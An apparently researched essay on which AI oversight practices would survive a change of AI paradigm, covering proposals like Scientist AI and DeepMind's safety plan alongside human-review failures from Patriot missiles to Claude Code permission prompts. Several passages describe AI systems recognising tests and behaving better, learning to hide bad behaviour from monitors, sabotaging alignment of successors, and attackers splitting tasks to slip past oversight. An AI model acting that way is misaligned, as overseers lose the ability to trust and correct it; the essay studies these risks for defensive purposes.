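Even a Predictor that met a strict mathematical definition of indifference to consequences could steer some outcomes. In one toy example, a number goes up or down at random, and predictions affect which way it goes. The definition rules out a Predictor that pushes the number towards 10 from both sides, but allows one that pushes it towards zero, because zero is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues say the strength of the protection depends on how many such symmetries a situation has, but they do not analyse this.

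The guarantee doesn't cover deliberate misuse, malicious queries, agents built on top of the Predictor, or honest mistakes caused by a lack of data or computing power. The step that separates facts from claims has a list of requirements but no finished algorithm. *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) reported in July 2026 that LawZero had about 40 staff and hadn't settled on an eventual product. LawZero's immediate goal was a guardrail for other companies' models. That month LawZero announced that NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and testing the core components at scale. Be Giant reported in November that LawZero planned to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

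The main objection is that companies want agents, and the guarantee covers a predictor that isn't an agent. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) predicts that economic pressure will turn the most influential systems into autonomous agents, even if AI could be superhuman without agency. Bengio told Rob Wiblin in April 2026 that an honest predictor could become an agent by estimating which actions would achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. He believes similar mathematics will give similar guarantees for such agents, but the published result doesn't cover them.

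Scientist AI's use as a guardrail is also open to question. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend guards that are simple programs engineers can verify, while the Predictor would be a large neural network. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) argues that such a filter can't reliably block every harmful prompt to a more powerful AI, and that if the filter is equally capable, there is no clear reason to use the untrusted AI. A guardrail that blocked most harmful actions could still be worth having, and *AI Safety* treats Scientist AI as one of several partly independent controls.

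### Guaranteed safe AI

Supporters of "guaranteed safe AI" want a system to prove mathematically, before it acts, that its plan meets a specification. People write the specification, which states what must never happen, and a formal model of the relevant part of the world. A simple program checks the proof. In a hospital, the model might describe how fluids affect blood pressure, and the specification might set limits that no treatment plan may cross.

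The program's check doesn't depend on how the AI arrived at its plan, so it would work for both a rule engine and a neural network. Although the proposal calls for building AI in a special way, its central safeguard is one of the best candidates for a practice that carries over to other kinds of AI.

*Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million programme run by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), set out to develop the language and software for such models, specifications and proofs. ARIA (2025) reported in November that it had abandoned the selection process for the programme's second technical area and was widening the first into a general toolkit for mathematical assurance. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* still leaves open which systems and behaviours people can model formally. ARIA expects the first applications to be in cybersecurity and microelectronics. These are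 sensible choices because programs and chip designs already have exact descriptions, but they are very different from settings such as a hospital ward.

A proof is only as reliable as the model and specification it is based on. Engineers could have proved that the Mars Polar Lander's software met its requirements, and it would still have switched off the engines too early. This is the main objection to guaranteed safe AI, and it is strongest when the system operates around people, because nobody can describe their behaviour exactly.

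### Objective-driven AI

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, thinks language models are the wrong foundation because they produce one word after another without planning ahead. In the objective-driven AI he has proposed since 2022, a system uses a learned model of the world to predict the results of different actions. It scores each possible plan and looks for the best one. Part of the score reflects how well the plan does the task, and part comes from fixed guardrails, such as a heavy penalty for moving a robot arm quickly near a person. LeCun argues that this would make the system controllable, because it would have to take the guardrails into account every time it made a plan.

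Parts of this design exist. In 2025 Meta, where LeCun was then chief AI scientist, released V-JEPA 2, a model that learned from video to predict what happens next. After further training on robot videos, it planned the movements of robot arms that picked up objects and put them down elsewhere. It chose those movements essentially by minimizing the distance between the predicted scene and a picture of the goal. The experiment showed that planning with a learned model can work, but it didn't test whether guardrails would keep people safe.

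Someone also has to write the guardrails in LeCun's design, much as Scientist AI's designers have to say which outcomes count as harm. Bengio and colleagues leave that question open and say that an answer that held up under optimisation "would, on its own, arguably already solve the alignment problem." They think an imperfect answer is good enough for their purposes, because the Predictor's training never uses the list of harms. LeCun's design has less room for error. The system searches for the plan that scores best on its objectives, so if the guardrails leave out a kind of harm, a plan that causes it may score well.

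## The case that some practices carry over and others do not

People in the middle think each oversight practice relies on certain facts about the system or its overseers, and carries over as long as those facts hold. A safety team therefore needs to know which facts its practices rely on. In its published safety plan, Google DeepMind states the plan's assumptions, including what would make it obsolete.

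### A safety plan with stated assumptions

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out how DeepMind intends to prevent severe harm from AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. The approach relies on the *current paradigm continuation assumption*, that today's way of developing the most advanced AI will remain the main route to more capable AI for the foreseeable future.

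Shah and colleagues define today's way of building AI by three ideas. Developers scale up computing power and data, systems turn these into ability through learning and search, and better algorithms make the process more efficient. This definition covers far more than language models. It includes a system that learns to play Go and searches through possible moves, so a lab could abandon the transformer and still satisfy the assumption that today's approach continues. Their two examples of AI outside the definition are systems that barely use learning, such as expert systems, and human minds copied into computers.

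Much of DeepMind's plan assumes only that the AI uses learning and search. A system that learns needs a signal of which actions are good, and people may not be able to provide one if the system is more capable than they are. DeepMind proposes "amplified oversight", which uses AI to help people judge AI. For example, two copies of a model might point out flaws in each other's answers to a human judge. Because doing this for every case would be expensive, a cheaper monitor would check everything and pass on only the most suspicious cases. None of this requires a transformer, but the two copies must be able to explain themselves to a person.

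The plan's second line of defence relies on even fewer assumptions about the AI. Developers treat the model like an employee who might be a spy, limiting its access, logging its actions and confining it to a closed environment. A contributor to the plan later said that much of this work depends only on the AI being a program running on a computer.

The assumption could turn out false in two ways. Progress could stall before AI becomes dangerous, in which case much of DeepMind's safety research would lose its relevance, but the danger it addresses would not arise either. Or a new paradigm could replace the current one, and DeepMind would have to "fundamentally reconsider" its approach. Shah and colleagues don't expect a new paradigm soon, because rival approaches lack the money and trained staff, investors have little reason to back them while present methods keep improving, and no alternative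 comes close to matching those methods. They concede that rising costs could make a cheaper method more attractive.

DeepMind's plan also depends on architecture in a less obvious way. It sets aside goal drift, the risk that a system's aims change as it reasons and forms new concepts, partly because current architectures give up much of their capacity for long sequential reasoning in exchange for faster training. A new architecture without that trade-off could bring back the risk, which the plan would not address, even if the system still learned and searched as DeepMind assumes.

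### If the first dangerous AI is not a language model

An alignment researcher who planned to work on language models wanted to know whether the work would still be useful if the first AI capable of taking over were something else. That AI might learn mainly by updating a memory bank, combine neural networks with symbolic rules, or be a group of agents much more powerful than any of its members. The researcher assumed that the new system wouldn't be wildly superhuman and that people could train it to do specific things, so the argument doesn't cover systems that run on hand-written rules.

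*Direct transfer* means applying the same research to the new system. Black-box tests, which need only inputs and outputs, should run without changes. Researchers could also repeat many experiments, such as training a model to have a hidden objective and seeing whether another team can find it.

It is less clear whether methods for studying a model's internals would transfer. A common one breaks a network's activity into components, only a few of which are active at once, and interprets each by looking at when it activates. One researcher expects this to work on other kinds of AI because any general system needs only a fraction of its knowledge for a given task. One hypothesis also holds that different systems trained on the same world come to represent it in similar ways. If so, people might be able to use a language model to translate another system's internal states into English. Early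 work suggests this is feasible for language models, but that is weak evidence that it would work for other kinds of systems.

*Indirect transfer* means using language models to help build, train and monitor their successors. Trustworthy models could watch a new system for signs of trouble, but misaligned ones might sabotage the work. The access limits and monitoring in DeepMind's plan can stop a misaligned model from causing a disaster, but they can't make it try its best to align the next model. So these practices, which seem the easiest to apply to a new kind of AI, do little to help people build it safely.

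The researcher gave three reasons why transfer might fail:

- Some research depends on quirks of the architecture, and the clearest example is research on chain of thought.
- New systems may generalise differently from their training.
- Better-aligned language models may also be more useful to people racing to build their dangerous successors.

Poor generalisation is the most awkward problem for overseers because they may not notice it. A test that reliably detects flattery in language models could run on another system with no change to its code and still produce a score, but if that score doesn't help predict how the system behaves, the test has not transferred.

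*Will LLM alignment scale to general AI alignment?* (2025) describes a failure that doesn't require a new architecture. Attackers used Anthropic's model Claude for cyber espionage by splitting the work into small tasks that each looked innocent. An overseer who checks each task separately can miss their combined purpose. The post offers some hope that a model coordinating the whole operation would need enough context to recognise what it was doing. Shah and colleagues see a related weakness in their access restrictions. If dangerous abilities came from combining parts that are easy to copy, an attacker could rebuild a part without its safeguards.

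### How likely a change of paradigm is

*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report from June 2026, distinguishes evolutions of the current paradigm, which many researchers are already pursuing with the largest models, from paradigm shifts. Evolutions include near-unlimited memory and learning that continues after deployment, and the report predicts that some of them will be necessary for human-level AI. Paradigm shifts are larger changes, such as completely new architectures or training procedures, and will probably come when the evolutions reach their limits. The report gives no probability for these shifts and calls predicting them "near impossible".

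An evolution can disrupt oversight as much as a shift can. If a model keeps learning after a hospital approves it in March, the approval may be weak evidence of how the model behaves in June. The report's examples of evolution even include Mamba, an architecture without the transformer's central mechanism.

*New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a May 2026 essay from Astral Codex Ten, estimates when the next big changes in AI will come. It uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. Transformers appeared nine years ago, so by this rule the next change as big should come in about nine years. A change as big as deep learning should take about sixteen. The essay puts the chance of a change as big as transformers at 25% within three years, and of one as big as deep learning at 25% within five.

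These figures fit a simple formula. If *a* years have passed since the last change of a given size, the chance that the next one comes within *t* years is:

*t / (a + t)*

The chance is 50% when *t* equals *a* and 25% when *t* is a third of *a*. A third of *a* is three years for transformers and just over five for deep learning.

The formula uses only the date of the last change, so it is more a disciplined guess than evidence about AI. The essay suggests changes may come sooner because the number of AI researchers has grown so fast. The formula also works for smaller changes. The essay dates chain-of-thought reasoning to 2024, so the formula gives an even chance of another change of that size within two years. Such a change may matter more to overseers than the bigger ones, because chain of thought gave them something new to read and a similar change could take it away.

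A new paradigm might arrive with little warning. Astral Codex Ten argues that AI companies won't risk one while scaling still works, but that if scaling stalls, they will spend a few months trying out ideas they already have. They could then give the most successful idea enormous computing power at once. Shah and colleagues are more doubtful that companies could scale up a new paradigm so suddenly, because their infrastructure is built for the current one and a new one would have trouble using it as efficiently.

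Other estimates vary widely, partly because they answer different questions. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reported on an early 2025 survey in which 76% of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Some respondents may have changed their minds since then, because AI has now produced proofs of long-open conjectures. One AI safety researcher gave a 65% chance that, if AGI arrives before 2035, it will come basically from scaling language models, but could imagine changing that estimate to anywhere between 30% and 90%.

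*Foom & Doom 1* predicts that superintelligence will come from a simple core of intelligence that nobody has discovered yet. Its author guesses that more than 95% of safety researchers disagree and think language models are on a continuous path to superintelligence. If the essay is right, the new kind of AI might need very little further research to become superhuman, and companies might never deploy a weaker version. Overseers would then have no chance to find out which practices still worked.

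### Sorting practices by what they assume

Nobody can say when the next change will come or what it will be, but a team can still work out which of its practices would be in trouble. The arguments above suggest asking which of these things a practice relies on:

- **(a) Access:** someone can see the system's inputs and outputs and control its permissions.
- **(b) People:** human reviewers have enough time, attention and skill.
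- **(c) Readability:** people can follow how the system reaches its results.
- **(d) No reaction:** the system doesn't change its behaviour because someone is overseeing it.

Access should survive almost any change, because every system in the three paradigms takes inputs, produces outputs and runs on a computer that someone controls. Human limits carry over too, so a practice that fails because reviewers get bored will keep failing. Changes in design affect readability most, as the sepsis alerts showed.

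The last assumption is easy to overlook because, for most of AI's history, no system could violate it. A sepsis alert with three thresholds cannot detect an audit, but an agent might recognise a test and behave better than usual. The assumption can fail even if the agent isn't plotting. Shah and colleagues warn that a model trained on a monitor's verdicts may learn to hide bad behaviour instead of stopping it.

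| Practice | Relies on | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting permissions from outside the system | a | Should transfer, unless the system can break the limits |
| Logging actions | a, and b if people read the logs | Recording should transfer, but people may not keep up with the volume |
| Human approval of each output | b, often c | The reviewers' weaknesses should transfer more reliably than the benefits |
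| Checking accuracy against known outcomes | a, d | Should transfer where the task has a clear right answer |
| Testing before deployment | a, d | The procedure should transfer, but the results may mislead |
| Reading a system's rules or reasoning | c, d | Should fail unless the new design also exposes its reasoning |
| Shutdown | a, b, d | Should transfer if someone notices in time and the system doesn't resist |

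The details of a practice can change where it belongs in the table. Telling an agent in its prompt to leave the payroll database alone works only if the agent complies, but withholding the database password doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation.

Evidence could refute these predictions. For instance, if outside limits on permissions stopped reducing harm when companies moved from ordinary software to agents, the test would have failed on its easiest case. The test also covers only the assumptions that someone has thought of. An engineer listing the assumptions for expert systems in 1980 would probably have left out (d).

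### Several safeguards with the same weakness

Safety teams often combine practices in the hope that one will catch what another misses. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show that the benefit depends heavily on whether the safeguards fail for the same reasons. If ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion times. If they always fail together, they fail 10% of the time, the same as a single safeguard.

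Dung and Mai examined seven techniques for aligning AI and seven conditions that might defeat them, such as a sudden jump in ability or collusion between AI systems. Five of the conditions could defeat the most common technique, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to produce answers that people would rate highly. The same five, plus collusion, could defeat two other techniques, one that has an AI do the rating and one that uses a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. All three depend on much the same training process, so using them together adds less protection than it seems to.

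Two other techniques complement each other better. One has AI systems debate in front of a human judge, and the other finds and alters the internal activity linked to concepts such as honesty. The only one of the seven conditions that clearly threatens both is that a model might generalise dangerously from its alignment training. It threatens every technique they studied except Scientist AI, which they expect to be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future.

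Dung and Mai based these ratings on reasoning rather than experiments, and call them "highly exploratory". The ratings also aren't entirely consistent with the discussion. In their table, Dung and Mai rate one technique, in which a person splits hard tasks among weaker AIs, as safe from deception and collusion, but in the discussion they say it may be prone to both.

The study leaves out monitoring and other safeguards for models that are already misaligned, but the same reasoning applies to them. Suppose a company has three monitors that all read a model's chain of thought. If the next model's architecture hides that reasoning, all three will stop working at once, and a fourth monitor of the same kind wouldn't have helped. An outside limit on the model's permissions would remain in place. But tests, monitors and shutdown procedures can all fail if a system reacts to oversight, so even a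 varied set of safeguards may share a weakness.

Dung and Mai also recommend keeping some methods in reserve in case conditions change. If a new paradigm can replace the current one within months, a company would have to develop these methods before knowing which change it would need them for.

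## Does human review fail in the same way everywhere?

Failures of human review that come from the reviewers should be much the same whether people are checking hand-written rules, a trained model or a language model, while failures that come from the system's design should change with the design. Plenty of evidence exists, but it is hard to compare because it comes from jobs as different as investigating benefit fraud and reading mammograms.

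### Fraud investigators in Michigan

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a rule-based program called MiDAS to detect and penalise fraudulent benefit claims. Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* reports that it wrongly accused about 40,000 people, some of whom lost their tax refunds, cars or homes. In January 2024 a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 of them.

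The program decided many cases alone and referred others to an investigator. The agency later reviewed both kinds and reversed 85% of the 40,195 fraud findings that the program had made alone, and 44% of the 22,589 that an investigator had also handled (*Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*, 2017).

The error rate was half as high in cases that went to an investigator, but the investigators may not be the reason. The cases weren't assigned at random, and the agency doesn't explain why some went to an investigator, so those cases may have been stronger from the start. The figures also leave out people who appealed, who may have had the best grounds for appealing.

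In most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they weren't entitled to, but hadn't intended fraud. A program can find an overpayment by comparing claims with wage records, but the records don't show whether the claimant lied or misunderstood a form. Investigators had an advantage over the software here because they could at least ask.

The 2017 release *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* gives the reasons for the first 6,872 reversals among cases that staff had handled. In 72% of them, the agency had averaged the person's wages over a whole quarter. Suppose a woman earns $5,200 in four weeks, loses her job, and claims benefits for the other nine weeks of the quarter. Averaging turns her earnings into $400 a week for 13 weeks, so she seems to have been working while she claimed benefits. The US Department of Labor later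 disallowed the practice.

Averaging alone invalidated about a third of the staff-handled cases the agency had reviewed by then. The investigators presumably accepted averaging because it was the agency's own practice. Adding a person doesn't help if the person follows the same wrong rule as the machine, and that would be just as true if the machine were a neural network.

### Patriot and Aegis

A fraud investigator may have days to decide, but a missile crew may have only seconds. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence units fired at nine enemy missiles and two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18. Three airmen died. The software had mistaken the Tornado for a missile that homes in on radar and the F/A-18 for a ballistic missile.

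John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, led a study of why the crews had not prevented the shootdowns. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) traces them to decisions that other people had made years earlier. Designers automated what they could and left the remaining tasks to the crews, without working out what those tasks were or whether people could do them. Tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the training did not cover this. Crews practised routines instead of judgment, and the Army put inexperienced people in key posts. After Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War, the culture around Patriot also encouraged "trusting the system without question."

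An extra human check failed as well. Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars* that commanders wanted a second look before any launch after the loss of the Tornado. They ordered units to put their launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode, in which it fires unless someone stops it. Radar interference then produced the track of a missile that didn't exist. An officer ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them, but in automatic mode a ready launcher fires at once. The interceptor found no missile and hit the F/A-18. The officer had either forgotten or never known what the order would do, which in Leveson's terms is a faulty process model.

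Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system", even if someone is sitting at the controls. He had warned the Army about this in 1992, in a paper based largely on general research into people and automation. By Hawley's account, a member of the Army's investigating team later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened. If research on other machines was enough to foresee the failure, Patriot's particular software probably wasn't the main cause.

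CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that the Navy's Aegis system and the Army's Patriot can do much the same things automatically, but that the two services supervise them differently. The Army's guidance made automatic mode the default. The Navy has several qualified sailors work on identifying each contact, and one of its training manuals warns that the identification equipment may be faulty.

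Aegis crews have made the opposite mistake. In 1988 the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly identified the plane as civilian and climbing, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian ships at the time, reported a military aircraft that was descending. The accident suggests that people who have learned to doubt a machine may doubt it when it is right, but there have been too few of these accidents to show which service has the safer approach.

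### Drug alerts and the arithmetic of alarms

Doctors usually override warnings from their prescribing software. When a doctor orders a drug, rule-based software checks the order against the patient's record and warns of problems such as an allergy. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which doctors overrode between 46% and 96% of these warnings. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 warnings about drug interactions in 2020 and gave no reason for 13% of those overrides.

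Overriding a warning isn't necessarily a mistake, since the patient may have taken the drug safely before. Depending on the study, experts judged between 29% and 100% of the overrides appropriate. One of the studies in Poly and colleagues' review breaks the figures down by type of warning:

| What the alert warned about | Alerts that doctors overrode | Overrides that experts judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
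| Drug allergy | 77% | 92% |
| Kidney function | 78% | 12% |
| The patient's age | 79% | 39% |
| Interaction between two drugs | 60% | 12% |
| Duplicate drug | 29% | 82% |

Doctors overrode allergy and kidney warnings at almost the same rate, although overriding a kidney warning was usually wrong. Some may have stopped reading the warnings closely enough to tell the difference.

This is less careless than it sounds. Suppose 1% of prescriptions are dangerous, and the software detects 90% of those but also raises a false alarm for 10% of the safe ones. Out of 10,000 prescriptions, 100 are dangerous and 90 of them set off an alarm. So do 990 of the 9,900 safe ones. That makes 1,080 alarms, of which only about 8% are real. In general:

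*share of alarms that are real = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)*

Here *p* is the share of cases that are bad, *d* is the share of bad cases that the system detects, and *f* is the share of good cases that set off a false alarm.

A doctor who dismissed all 1,080 alarms without reading them would be right 92% of the time but would miss 90 dangerous prescriptions. Even if the software caught every dangerous prescription, the share of real alarms would rise only from 8% to 9%. For half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to about 0.9%. If only one prescription in a thousand were dangerous, fewer than 1% of alarms would be real.

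The formula doesn't depend on how the system works, so a neural network or a language model with the same three numbers would produce the same flood of false alarms. People's responses to frequent alarms also seem to follow a pattern. Légat, Van Laere and colleagues (2018) report in *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* that doctors are more likely to accept a warning they rarely see. At two large medical centres, the share of allergy warnings that doctors overrode rose from 83% in 2004 to 88% in 2013.

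But engineers can change the numbers by changing the design, as the San Diego group seems to have done by adding a language model to COMPOSER. So although alert fatigue is a human weakness, a better system can relieve it.

### Supervising trained models

Human review of self-driving test cars can fail because the supervisor may have nothing to do for a long time and then have to act within seconds. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman walking across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to Smart Cities Dive's summary of findings by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, the car's software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification of her, so it could not predict her path. It recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact.

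Uber had put an operator behind the wheel to deal with such failures. According to Fortune (2019), she was watching a video on a mobile device. Less than five months earlier, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, and the unit running the tests had no formal safety plan. She had been operating the car for about 19 minutes, according to the NTSB's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*. A company evidently can't count on every operator to pay attention, even within Bainbridge's half-hour limit.

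The software and the operator failed for different reasons. Uber told the investigators that its revised software would have identified the woman and begun braking more than four seconds before the impact, but that fix is specific to one system. The operator's inattention would have been dangerous with any software that drove well enough to make monitoring it boring, and a second person in the car might have helped whichever software was driving.

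Experiments can show how often supervisors miss errors that hurt nobody, which accident reports can't. The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes a mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, and each image came with a suggested rating that they believed was from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

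The AI product didn't exist and the researchers had made up its suggestions, so no real system's architecture could have caused the radiologists' errors. This is good evidence that people will defer to a machine simply because they think it works. The study can't show whether a real model's mistakes are easier or harder to notice than invented ones, and an error rate of 12 in 40 is higher than most hospitals would accept.

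In a larger simulation, wrong AI advice made 223 health professionals less accurate than they were with no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, which describes that study, adds that people defer more when a result is harder to check and that explanations don't reliably help. According to research cited in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the machine's answer is easier than solving the problem alone, which may explain why they don't always help.

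How easy it is to check an answer often depends on the system's design, as with the Saudi sepsis score and COMPOSER. So the tendency to defer may be human, but a system's architecture can make it stronger or weaker. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly notes that automation bias appeared with older, non-AI automation and again with AI tools, and that its size seems to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias among pathologists, notes that earlier findings conflict on whether time pressure makes the bias worse.

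### Reviewing language models

In the summer of 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan took part in a randomised trial reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-4o. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the suggestions for three cases. These physicians scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others.

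After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points across all six cases. If both groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the gap on the other three was about 28 points. But because the trial had no group without AI, the result doesn't show how much of the gap came from getting bad advice and how much from missing out on good advice.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, did measure how physicians performed alone. They built CORA, an assistant that uses a language model to answer dermatology questions and cites its sources. In 736 decisions, 46 physicians answered alone, then saw CORA's answer and sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

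But when CORA was wrong, physicians who had started with the right answer were more likely to abandon it if a source seemed to support CORA. They kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases when no source seemed to, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one did. These are small numbers. The physicians also rated the sources themselves, so some may have been persuaded by CORA's answer first and then judged its sources favorably. On the other hand, the physicians in the study answered before seeing CORA's answer, which is known to reduce over-reliance. Physicians who open such a tool before forming an opinion may do worse.

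Coding agents involve a different kind of review. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask the user for permission before it runs a command on their computer. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. But the requests appear for almost everything, so users have the same reason to stop reading them as doctors have to stop reading drug alerts.

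To test whether people do stop reading the requests, Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers and replace one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused it early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more requests. This looks like fatigue, unless the quickest and least careful testers also got through the most requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. Anthropic also published the figures to support replacing the requests with an automatic check, so it had an interest in showing that people review them badly.

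The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, though they may often do so because they want something different, not because they have spotted a danger. Still, people who approve single commands with little scrutiny are evidently willing to read and refuse larger pieces of work that arrive less often. The model is the same in both cases, so a developer might improve review considerably just by changing what it asks people to approve.

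Lawyers have had a simpler check to make, since anyone can look up a citation online for free to see whether the case exists. In 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan penalised two lawyers for a brief that cited court cases ChatGPT had made up. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, reports that a database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin had reached 2,334 such incidents by November 2026. Most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers, according to Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*. These lawyers could have caught the errors by looking up the citations, but they didn't.

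The count has been falling, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes this largely to better models and tools. If he is right, those improvements have done more to reduce the problem than three years of embarrassing headlines. But *AI Hallucination Cases* counts only invented material that a court has dealt with in a decision, so the count would also fall if the errors were becoming harder for judges to notice.

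Scientific publishing has the same problem despite having more reviewers. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that papers from 2025 contain 146,932 references to works that don't exist. Preprint moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them.

### What is new with foundation models

Invented citations are both a new kind of error and a new example of an old weakness in human review. A conventional legal database may return an irrelevant case, but it can't make up a convincing one. Reviewers could once assume that a case with a name, a court and a date was real, and many still seem to assume this.

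Language models can also give persuasive reasons for a wrong answer, whereas an Epic sepsis score of 20 comes with no supporting argument. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) suggests that fluent explanations make a language model's advice seem more credible than advice from older automated systems. This is plausible, and the effect of CORA's sources gives it some support, but *Augmentation or erosion* found no study that had directly tested whether fluency makes automation bias worse. Fluency isn't necessary for automation bias, since the radiologists in the mammogram experiment deferred heavily to a rating that came with no explanation.

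As models improve, the errors that remain may be harder to find. Hicks describes AI-written briefs that concede points the client didn't need to give up, or that drop strong arguments from earlier filings. Software can detect an invented case, but someone has to read a real case to see that it doesn't support the argument, and only a lawyer who knows the client can recognise a needless concession. A reviewer who relies on the software check could become more confident while missing the more serious mistakes.

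Volume is also a problem, because a coding agent can generate work for its reviewer all day, whereas the number of patients limits how many sepsis alerts a hospital can produce. Anthropic says its permission requests can require a developer to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. At one minute each, 200 requests would take more than three hours, time the developer could have better spent writing some of the code.

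The reviewer may be worse at the task than the system, which is the hardest change to deal with. In a 2024 trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Those with a language model scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that in two later trials, physicians working with a model did better in some respects than physicians without one, but did not reliably beat the model alone.

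The counts in Chanda and colleagues' study show how this can happen. They imply that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%. Physicians using CORA gave the right answer in 31 of the 92 cases where it was wrong, but they gave a wrong answer in 67 cases where it was right. Accepting every answer CORA gave would therefore have been more accurate than having physicians decide with its help.

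The review could still be worthwhile. If the 31 errors included the ones most likely to kill a patient, catching them could outweigh 67 lesser mistakes. A hospital would need to know how serious both sets of errors were, which an accuracy score doesn't measure.

Human reviewers of AI can face the problem Bainbridge described, in which operators must check a computer that makes better decisions than they do. An expert could at least take time to study the criteria those computers used. A language model has no list of criteria to study, so the reviewer has to judge its answers directly.

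### How to tell a human cause from an architectural one

None of these studies compares the same reviewers across all three paradigms. The Patriot crews and the radiologists both trusted a machine too much, but they differed in training, time and stakes, among other things. To separate the causes, an experiment would need to have the same clinicians judge advice from a rule-based score, a trained model and a language model about the same patients. It would also need a group that received no advice, which the trial in Pakistan lacked.

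A system's architecture can affect reviewers only through what reaches them, such as the errors it makes, the reasons it shows and the amount of work it produces. Researchers could vary these one at a time:

| What the researchers do | If the cause is human | If the cause is architectural |
|---|---|---|
| Show real errors from each system as bare recommendations, without reasons | Clinicians miss a similar share of each system's errors | They miss many more of one system's errors |
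| Add what each system normally displays: a sum, a risk score or a written explanation | The share they miss hardly changes | The share changes, and by different amounts |
| Increase the number of recommendations in a sitting from 10 to 100 | Performance drops by about the same amount for every system | It drops much further for one system than for the others |

Researchers comparing systems should use real errors, because inventing the mistakes, as in the mammogram experiment, removes one of the main ways the systems might differ. They would also have to ensure that each system is wrong equally often, because people may trust a system less after seeing it fail a few times.

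The results might well be mixed. A fluent explanation can mislead only people who are open to persuasion, so a large change in the second row would point to both the reviewer and the system as causes. That finding would still be useful, because a hospital can change what its software displays much more easily than it can change how people respond to explanations.

Such a study would have to be larger than most so far. Researchers would need nearly 400 decisions about wrong advice for each system to distinguish reviewers who catch 40% of errors from reviewers who catch 50%, by the usual statistical standards, and more if each clinician made several of the decisions. Chanda and colleagues' finding about sources is based on 48 such decisions.

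Hospitals could collect some of this evidence without an experiment. The four US health systems that replaced Epic's regression model with its tree-based one could have recorded how many wrong alerts clinicians recognised before and after the switch, which would have shown whether the change of architecture affected clinicians' ability to spot errors. A hospital that replaces either kind of model with a language model could make the same comparison for a change of paradigm.

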